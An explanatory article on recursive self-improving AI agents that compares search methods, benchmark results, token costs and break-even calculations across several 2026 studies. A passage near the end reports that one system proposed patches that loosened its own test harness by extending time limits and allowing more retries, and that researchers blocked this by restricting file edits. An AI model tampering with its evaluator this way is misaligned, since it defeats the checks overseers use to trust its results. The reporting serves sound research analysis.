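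- every self-modification costs exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.

The theorem also assumes that the machine knows how useful each agent is, so it doesn't need to spend anything on testing.

In the proof, the machine repeatedly chooses between a parent and its newest child. The chosen version becomes the next parent and produces the next child. The machine can't return to the other branch, so the final agent must come from the chosen version's clade. A version's CMP is therefore the expected performance of the final agent if the machine chooses that version. Choosing the version with the higher CMP, or the parent in a tie, gives the same decision as a proof about which choice leads to the better outcome.

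It is reasonable to assume that tests are repeatable for a benchmark that an engineer can reset. Counting only the final agent is reasonable during development, but not for a system already in service, where the 19-round calculation applies. Assuming that proofs use no resources leaves out the problem Schmidhuber illustrated with the empty fridge, where thinking too long can itself be the mistake. Assuming that all modifications use equal resources is also unrealistic if one candidate is a small prompt edit and another requires retraining a model.

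More importantly, the theorem is about the true CMP, which depends on the future. It doesn't show that the pooled success rate is close to the true CMP, so the evidence for using that rate as an estimate has to come from experiments.

### How well the estimate worked

After each search finished, Wang and colleagues found the best score among each version's descendants and calculated how closely it correlated with the system's own ranking of versions. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine rank versions by each version's own benchmark performance. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, they left the version's own tests and the entire branch containing its best descendant out of the estimate, which would otherwise have included part of the answer.

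SWE-bench Verified-60 is a set of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The weighted correlations give more influence to predictions based on more tests.

| Ranking used by | Verified-60, weighted | Verified-60, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |

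The pooled estimate did best in all four columns, but on Verified-60 its lead nearly disappears without the weighting. Each correlation also comes from a different search tree, and the versions within a tree aren't independent. A parent, grandparent and great-grandparent may all have the same best descendant, so a single successful line can strongly affect the correlation. The figures are evidence that descendants' results predict later success better than a version's own score does, but weaker evidence than the gap between 0.778 and 0.285 suggests.

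In the main comparison, all three systems started from the same agent, with a budget of 800 tests.

| System | Verified-60 | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

One agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks (56.7%) and the other solved 32 (53.3%). Even if their results differed on only two tasks, chance alone would give both to the same agent half the time. SICA solved 30, but it hit repeated errors after 360 tests and so used less than half of its budget. The accuracy figures are therefore very weak evidence of which system is best.

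The saving in computing time is much larger than the difference in accuracy, but it comes largely from scheduling. The Huxley-Gödel Machine starts a new test or modification as soon as a processor is free. The Darwin Gödel Machine could do the same without estimating any agent's potential.

A larger run gives better evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine improves agents. The run began with a stronger agent and used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The success rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, a gain of 41 tasks. This gain is about 2.6 standard errors if the two scores are independent, but it is probably somewhat inflated because the system selected the agent on the same tasks.

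Wang and colleagues then tested the evolved agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark. On the 207 tasks not in SWE-bench Verified, it scored 40.1%, up from the starting agent's 34.8%. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, scored 39.6% with the same language model, one task fewer. With the larger model GPT-5, the evolved agent solved 57.0% of all 300 tasks, while the best human-designed agent with officially checked results had solved 56.7%.

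These runs didn't include another self-improving system for comparison, so they can't show whether the estimate of potential was responsible for the results. The smaller comparison can't isolate the estimate's effect either, because the systems differ in how they choose parents, allocate tests and schedule work. A clearer experiment would run the Huxley-Gödel Machine several times as designed and several times with parents chosen by their own scores, keeping everything else the same.

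### Transferring an improver to a new task

Zhang and colleagues assume that a better programmer is also better at reprogramming itself. This assumption has no obvious equivalent outside programming, since an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. The system in *Hyperagents* therefore separates the code that does the task from the code that writes the modifications, and lets the agent edit both.

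To measure how good the modifying code is, the researchers freeze it and let it create up to k new versions of a task agent. They define

improvement@k = test score of the best new version − test score of the starting version

choosing the best version on separate validation data. This measures improvement potential more directly than a pooled success rate, but every measurement takes a whole search.

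The researchers first had the system predict whether conferences would accept research papers and design rewards for training a simulated robot. From each of five runs, they selected the agent whose descendants had improved most over it, giving less weight to gains that took more generations. Then they moved these agents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and gave each 50 attempts to create a better grader.

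| What they transferred | Median improvement@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task code only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Modifying code only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the modifying code, which had gained a log for comparing scores across generations and a memory for conclusions and plans. One note was a proposal to combine generation 55, which judged papers most accurately but too harshly, with generation 64, which was better balanced. Y in the opening example represents this kind of change, which an ordinary benchmark score might not have reflected.

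The size of the gain is misleading, though, because the starting grader scored zero only because its answers weren't in the required format. Much of the improvement may come from fixing that one fault. When the full system instead started from a working human-designed grader and ran for 200 rounds, accuracy on the complete benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

The advantage also shrank in a longer test where the modifying code could continue to change. Experience on other tasks gave the transferred agents a clear head start. But after 200 rounds, the graders they produced scored 0.640, compared with 0.610 for graders from agents that started from scratch, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The agents that started from scratch may have nearly caught up because they learned the same habits, or because both groups were approaching the limit of the underlying language model's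 ability.

On Polyglot, the system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Letting the agent rewrite the code that modifies it gave no clear advantage in programming, where the older system's assumption is most plausible.

### Gains that shrink from round to round

If a system is getting better at improving itself, its updated improver should produce larger gains than the original when both start from the same version with the same budget. AIDE² showed no such advantage when an improved agent proposed its changes. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported this advantage for the MetaRSI system.

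MetaRSI can create training data, edit the harness or train the model's weights, and a scheduler chooses which to do next. A complete improvement run with a fixed budget is called a term. After each term, a higher-level agent revises the scheduler's instructions. The language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is used for all these roles, so the system does not rely on a stronger model.

For the first term, the average score on four programming, science and mathematics benchmarks rose by 10.9 points. For the second, Tan and colleagues gave the resulting system to both the original improver and the updated one. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. These are averages over five repetitions, so they are more reliable than the result of a single search.

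They then continued both runs to a fifth term.

| | Original improver | Updated improver |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in term 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Gain in term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total after five terms | 20.7 | 26.2 |

The updated improver stayed ahead, but its gains shrank too. If its 2.3-point advantage had repeated in each of the four later terms, its final lead would have been 9.2 points. The actual lead was 5.5. Updating the improver was still worthwhile if the update used few resources, but those resources came from a budget separate from the one both improvers shared.

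Tan and colleagues also measured how long changes to the improver lasted. With the higher-level agent, 68% of accepted changes were still in use one term later, compared with 38% without it. A forecast of Y's benefit should allow for this turnover as well as for shrinking gains.

Six stronger models followed a similar pattern on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the system could only create data and edit the harness. Their average gains were 7.3 points in the first term, 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third. The last gain is equivalent to solving about one more of the benchmark's 89 tasks. By then, the average score had reached 91.3%, which left little room for improvement.

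Limited room for improvement explains less of the decline for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose average score was still only about 66% after five terms with the updated improver. Tan and colleagues suggest that the system mostly rearranges abilities the model already has, and that real additions have to come from outside, such as from documents, instruments or people. They present this as a claim that later experiments could refute. Gains may instead have shrunk because the system fixed the easiest failures first. To distinguish the two explanations, a designer could give the system new information once its gains have nearly stopped and see whether they recover.

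### How well current agents do AI research

The experiments so far mostly concern harnesses or small amounts of training. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2 December 2026) tests agents on a wider range of the work of building language models. The benchmark has 45 tasks in ten areas, including choosing training data, designing models and making them run faster.

On each task, an agent gets a working baseline and up to 12 hours of computing on an H100 chip. It can check its progress as often as it likes, but a hidden test determines its final score:

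score = 100 × (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

For example, if the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, it has closed 71% of the gap to 100%. Results worse than the baseline get negative scores, down to −100.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the 13 models, averaging 29.7 over three attempts at every task, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4. No model averaged more than 6.2 on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They report that agents stop too early, test the wrong ideas and look for shortcuts. A better harness might partly correct these faults.

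The best possible result may be out of reach, so a score of 29.7 doesn't mean that the agent achieved 30% of what an expert would have. If a task counts a loss of zero as perfect, lowering the loss from 3.28 to 3.10 closes only 5.5% of the gap, though it would be a large improvement for a small language model. No model can reach zero on ordinary text, because the next word is never completely predictable. The low pre-training scores may therefore partly reflect the scoring scale.

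This problem affects comparisons between models less. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9, nearly five points less than GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out within about a month of it. Yi and Gosai consider proficiency at these tasks a minimum requirement for recursive self-improvement. The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent's results would help build a successor that does better research, and a system would need that information before accepting a change like Y.

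## Counting the cost of the improvement process itself

Before a change can pay off, it has to recover its improvement cost, meaning everything the system spent on proposing, testing and writing it. If a change costs I and then saves s on every task, it has saved n × s after n tasks, so it pays once

n > I / s

Suppose a system spends $500 finding C, which costs five cents less per task than the incumbent. C breaks even after 500/0.05 = 10,000 tasks. The saving can include gains on other objectives if the designer knows their price. If a person charges $5 to finish each failed task, C's extra percentage point of accuracy saves another five cents per task, and the break-even point falls to 5,000 tasks.

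Testing can easily become the largest part of I. Confirming C's one-point lead takes about 37,500 tasks per version, by the earlier sample-size formula. Running both versions on that many would cost about $73,000. At a gain of ten cents a task, recovering that money would take another 730,000 tasks, so this much certainty is worth paying for only in a very busy system.

The resources counted for the improvement process also have to include those used on failed candidates. AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 rewrites, so the gains from each accepted rewrite had to make up for the resources used on about 14 rewrites. In autoresearch, the gains from each of the 20 improvements had to make up for the resources used on 35 experiments.

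### Compiling only what runs often

Just-in-time compilers apply the same rule to each function in a program. Oracle explains that HotSpot, a widely used Java virtual machine, first interprets a function, running its instructions without compiling them, and compiles it later. With Java 8's default settings, HotSpot sends a function to a quick compiler after about 200 calls and to a more thorough one after about 5,000, or sooner if the function contains long loops. A function that runs only once during start-up and has no long loops is never compiled.

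Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, has used a similar arrangement. V8's *Maglev* reports that one web benchmark spent much of its time in functions that never ran often enough to reach the engine's top optimising compiler. A compiler that uses less compute can still speed up such functions. V8's *Sparkplug* describes one that skips optimisation and compiles so fast that the engine can use it at almost any time.

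The user guide to a research virtual machine for Java, Jikes RVM's *Adaptive Optimization System*, gives the full calculation. The system recompiles a function when

compile time + future running time after compiling < future running time without compiling

The system estimates the compile time from the function's size and the speed-up from earlier measurements. Nobody knows how much longer the function will run, so the system assumes that the remaining time will equal the time it has already run.

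Suppose compiling a function takes half a second and doubles its speed, and the system expects the function to run for as long as it already has. If it has run for 0.8 seconds, compiling gives an expected total of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 seconds, compared with 0.8 without compiling, so the system waits. After two seconds, compiling gives 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 seconds, compared with 2, so the system compiles it. A more thorough compilation that takes 1.2 seconds and triples the speed would give 1.87 seconds at that point, and it becomes the better choice only once the function has run for more than 4.2 seconds. The Jikes RVM source code treats doing nothing as the best option until a compilation level gives a lower total.

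### When future use is unknown

The assumption about future running time leads to a rule that limits the worst-case loss. In the ski-rental problem, a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $10, without knowing how many days of skiing are left. The rule is to rent until one more day would bring the total rent to the purchase price, then buy. A skier who stops within nine days has spent as little as possible. One who continues pays $9 in rent and $10 for the skis, or $19 in total, when buying on the first day would have cost $10. The skier therefore never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost.

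For a self-improving system, renting means keeping the current version, and buying means paying for a change. If a change would cost $500 and save five cents a task, the system makes it after 10,000 tasks, when making it at the start would have saved $500. Jikes RVM does the same when it compiles the function above after one second, since compiling at the start would by then have saved the half second that compiling takes.

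The factor-of-two guarantee requires knowing how many resources an improvement will take and how many it will save. A compiler's developers can measure typical speed-ups in advance, but a system searching for a better harness can't predict whether it will find one. If only one search in four succeeds, the rule should count the resources used by about four searches for each improvement. Even then, the guarantee no longer holds for every run, because some runs may need ten searches.

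### The RSI Tax

*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measures how many tokens several methods use to improve agents as the agents work through a stream of tasks. This count is the "tax" on recursive self-improvement (RSI), and it includes tokens used on updates that the method rejects. The agent is scored on each task before any method can learn from that task.

They compared six methods, all with fixed model weights:

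- Static makes no updates.
- ReasoningBank extracts lessons from each finished task and retrieves relevant ones later.
- EvoSkill writes and tests reusable files of instructions, called skills.
- Meta-Harness rewrites and tests the agent's control code.
- RRSI also rewrites and tests the harness, but discourages changes that suit only the benchmark.
- Simple Reflection with Notes, or SRN, keeps one short note of lessons.

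After every four tasks, SRN has the language model read excerpts from the failed attempts and rewrite a note, which the agent gets with each later task. The note can't exceed 2,048 tokens. SRN never tests whether a new note is better than the old one.

One stream contained 105 repository tasks in seven chains of 15, with everything the agent had learned erased between chains. The other contained the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a fixed order. Testing six methods with two language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, gave 6 × 2 × (105 + 89) = 2,328 scored combinations of method, model and task. The table shows accuracy and total tokens (in millions, including the tax).

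| Method | Repository, DeepSeek | Repository, GPT-6 Luna | Terminal, DeepSeek | Terminal, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 43.8%, 488 | 38.1%, 180 | 69.7%, 186 | 66.3%, 79 |
| ReasoningBank | 40.0%, 521 | 37.1%, 191 | 69.7%, 199 | 67.4%, 85 |
| EvoSkill | 41.0%, 1,167 | 40.0%, 612 | 71.9%, 899 | 68.5%, 359 |
| Meta-Harness | 45.7%, 977 | 40.0%, 496 | 77.5%, 763 | 65.2%, 318 |
| RRSI | 44.8%, 1,093 | 39.0%, 574 | 74.2%, 606 | 61.8%, 454 |
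| SRN | 48.6%, 493 | 41.0%, 157 | 78.7%, 215 | 68.5%, 87 |

SRN matched or beat the accuracy of Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI in every setting. On average it used 65.6% fewer tokens than Meta-Harness, 68.2% fewer than RRSI and 71.0% fewer than EvoSkill. It used 3.6% more tokens than Static and scored 4.7 points higher.

The accuracy figures are much less certain than the token counts. Over all four settings, SRN solved 225 of 388 tasks, Meta-Harness 217 and Static 207. SRN's lead over Static is about 1.3 standard errors if the results are independent, and its lead over Meta-Harness is smaller. The study therefore gives good evidence that the token-heavy methods weren't worth their tokens on these streams, but only weak evidence that the note improved accuracy.

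Testing accounted for 74.8% of the improvement overhead for Meta-Harness, 78.1% for EvoSkill and 93.6% for RRSI. On the DeepSeek terminal stream, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens re-testing versions it already had, compared with 182 million on the 89 tasks themselves. Without that re-testing, it would still have used 401 million tokens in total, nearly twice as many as SRN.

Some of the testing could not have affected any decision. In one update, Meta-Harness used 604,000 tokens testing a candidate that could not have been accepted, because the incumbent had already solved every test task and the acceptance rule required strictly higher accuracy. In another case, EvoSkill used 58 million tokens on an update that produced no proposal. It re-tested three old versions on four tasks each, then ran two more attempts to look for failures to learn from. Both attempts succeeded, so there were no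 failures to base a proposal on.

Both examples partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues adapted the methods to a stream of tasks. The original EvoSkill uses a fixed set of test tasks, so it doesn't have to re-test old versions whenever the recent tasks change. The original Meta-Harness keeps a population of versions and doesn't require a strict improvement. Using the methods as published might involve less overhead.

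The study also tracked whether later tasks used the results of each update. Updates that no later task used accounted for 23.7% of RRSI's tax, 37.9% of EvoSkill's, 52.8% of Meta-Harness's and 63.6% of ReasoningBank's. These shares aren't all waste, because a rejected candidate may still show the system what to try next.

### How long the agent has to work

The DeepSeek terminal stream shows how the break-even rule works on real data. Meta-Harness spent 578.45 million tokens on improvement. Its agents then used 184.13 million on the 89 tasks, compared with 185.55 million for Static, a saving of 1.42 million, or about 16,000 per task. On tokens alone, it would break even after

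578.45 million / (1.42 million / 89) ≈ 36,000 tasks

SRN would never make up for the tokens its improvement process used, because reading the note and working for longer raised token use on the tasks by 15.5%. Its benefit was accuracy, as it solved eight more tasks than Static, at about 3.6 million extra tokens each. Meta-Harness solved seven more than Static, at about 82 million each.

Whether those tasks were worth the tokens depends on what a failure costs. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, each extra solved task cost $8.20 with Meta-Harness and 36 cents with SRN. If a person charges $5 to finish a failed task, SRN was worthwhile on this stream and Meta-Harness wasn't. If the person charges $25, both were better than making no updates, but SRN was still better than Meta-Harness because it solved one more task and used 548 million fewer tokens.

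A longer deployment could reverse that ranking on total token use. Meta-Harness's agents used 30 million fewer tokens than SRN's on the 89 tasks. If updating stopped and each system kept using tokens at its current rate per task, Meta-Harness would have the lower total after about 1,700 tasks. That is far fewer than 36,000 because the comparison here is with an agent that uses more tokens per task.

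These projections are rough because the deployed version kept changing. The task totals include every version used during the stream, and the last version may be better or worse than the average. Each method also had little time to make up for the resources its updates used. In a chain of 15 repository tasks with updates after every fourth task, the last update can help with only three. A company that tunes a harness once and uses it for a year has much more time to make up for the resources used in tuning.

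Input tokens made up about 98% of the tax for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill, so the dollar cost of that tax depends heavily on the discount for cached input. Zhang and colleagues ran the terminal tasks in only one order and acknowledge that repeated runs are needed.

### Letting a model compare versions

Since testing takes most of the tokens, several systems from the autumn of 2026 are designed to do less of it. SIFT, described in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), uses a language model to read the code of two versions and judge which is likely to perform better, rather than shortening the tests as successive halving does. It compares each new version with up to ten strong existing ones. Ten comparisons cost 44 cents, while testing a version on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6.00.

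SIFT combines the results into one ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each version i a strength θᵢ such that

chance that i beats j = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

A version with strength 2 should beat one with strength 1 two-thirds of the time. The system uses this ranking and test scores to decide which versions to build on and which to test next, so it can build on a promising version before that version's test finishes.

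With Qwen3-Coder-30B, SIFT raised accuracy on Polyglot from 20.0% to 31.1% in 224 CPU-hours, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5% in 347 CPU-hours. The difference in accuracy is negligible. Most of SIFT's speed-up came from running tests and modifications in parallel, not from the judge.

The judge did add useful information. Its ranking of 50 versions had a correlation of 0.68 with their accuracy on Polyglot when it read complete files, compared with 0.40 when it read only the edits. In a search on Terminal-Bench, the top-scoring version solved 19 of 50 tasks, and the version the judge rated best solved 18. But on repeated runs of the full benchmark, the judge's choice averaged 36.7%, while the top-scoring version averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent. The judge had detected that the top-scoring version's main new feature was switched off by default.

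A weaker judge saves money but is less precise in ranking the top versions, where precision matters most. When Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5 as the judge, the overall correlation on Terminal-Bench hardly changed, but GPT-5 ordered pairs among its top five versions correctly only half the time, no better than chance. Each comparison used one search per judge.

### Searching without tests

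*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removes benchmark tests from the search. An agent edits its own code after reading records of earlier editing sessions. If it had trouble reading a long file in one session, for example, it might build a better file viewer in the next. Two lines of agents do this for ten rounds, and each can read the other's records. The agents can check their own edits but never see a benchmark task or score.

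The search cost $4.03 with DeepSeek models and $6.52 with GPT models. With DeepSeek, the two final agents solved 73.0% and 71.9% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and cost less per task than the initial agent, which solved 65.2%. Two searches guided by a ten-task test had cost $7.90 and $8.59 and achieved broadly similar results on other benchmarks.

The reported costs allow another break-even calculation. On SWE-bench Multilingual, one of the DeepSeek agents lowered the cost per task from 5.21 to 3.32 cents and raised accuracy from 68.3% to 73.3%. With a saving of 1.89 cents per task, the $4.03 search would pay for itself after about 210 tasks. However, the other agent solved one task fewer than the initial agent, which lowered accuracy to 66.7%, so a designer has to test both to know which to use. Testing all three agents on the 60 tasks sampled from the benchmark would add about $7 and move the break-even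 point to roughly 590 tasks.

That is still a modest number, but the $4.03 excludes both the final tests and the several pilot runs Yang and colleagues used to refine the instructions for the search. A designer who reuses the instructions wouldn't have to pay for those pilot runs.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that combines changes instead of choosing between them. ELITE prompts a language model for seven improvements to the same agent and builds each one separately. The model then reads all seven programs, identifies which changes fit together, and writes one new version containing them. ELITE keeps this version if it passes basic checks, such as whether the code runs and calls its tools correctly.

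The table gives the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with accuracy averaged over three runs. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. None of the systems used the other two benchmarks during its search.

| System | Task tests | Hours | API cost | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | – | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
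| Darwin Gödel Machine | 810 | 43.2 | $45 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 800 | 15.7 | $30 | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 0 | 4.9 | $8 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The two systems that used tests did slightly better on the 60 tasks that guided them and gained almost nothing on other tasks. They had probably adapted to those tasks, which ELITE couldn't do because it never received the results. In this experiment, the tests made the search use more resources and may also have steered it toward less useful changes.

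### What skipped tests would have caught

Ren and colleagues later tested the versions from one ELITE run and found that accuracy had fallen after two of the five accepted updates. The final version still reached 86.7% on SWE-bench Pro, but nothing in the system would have prevented the run from ending with an update that lowered accuracy.

One of the seven separate programs from the first successful round solved only two of the 60 tasks, while the others solved between 46 and 50. The combined version solved 49, so it didn't have the same fault. A system that picked one of the seven without testing could have chosen the one that hardly worked.

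The basic checks were essential. Without them, ELITE's average accuracy fell to 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, 51.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 45.3% on Polyglot, below the starting agent on all three. Relying on a judge was also risky. In a single run, a variant that chose one of the seven programs by SIFT-style comparisons, without any task tests, scored 85.0% on SWE-bench Pro but only 46.0% on Polyglot. SIFT itself still tests its promising versions, which limits the effect of the judge's mistakes.

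Testing protects performance only on the kinds of tasks tested, though. Another variant tested all seven programs on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best. It reached 91.7% on that benchmark but 62.0% on Polyglot, two points below the starting agent.

Dropping the tests also removes a score that patches could exploit, but the evaluator still needs protection. Fu and colleagues' system proposed patches that extended time limits or allowed more retries in the test harness, and they blocked these by restricting which files it could edit. A system that runs no tests during the search can't use hidden tests as a defence at that stage, so a person has to run them on the final version. None of these three studies measured whether the agents kept their safeguards.

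The break-even rule can help decide which tests to keep. A test pays when

chance of catching a bad change × loss per task × number of tasks > cost of the test

Testing a change on ten tasks costs $1.20 at the price of SIFT's Polyglot tests. Suppose one change in 100 makes accuracy collapse from 80% to 3%, and each failed task costs $5. A collapse would lose $3.85 a task, so the test prevents an expected loss of about 3.9 cents a task and pays for itself after about 31 tasks. Ten tasks are enough to detect such a collapse, because an agent with 80% accuracy has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving three or fewer.

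A five-point decline is much harder to catch. At 80% accuracy, the difference between two versions tested on 50 separate tasks each has a standard error of eight points, so even the $6.00 test would often miss the decline. To avoid paying for a large test after every change, a designer can give each new version the ten-task check and run a larger comparison with an older version after every few accepted changes. If accuracy has fallen, the system can go back to the older version, provided it kept the code.
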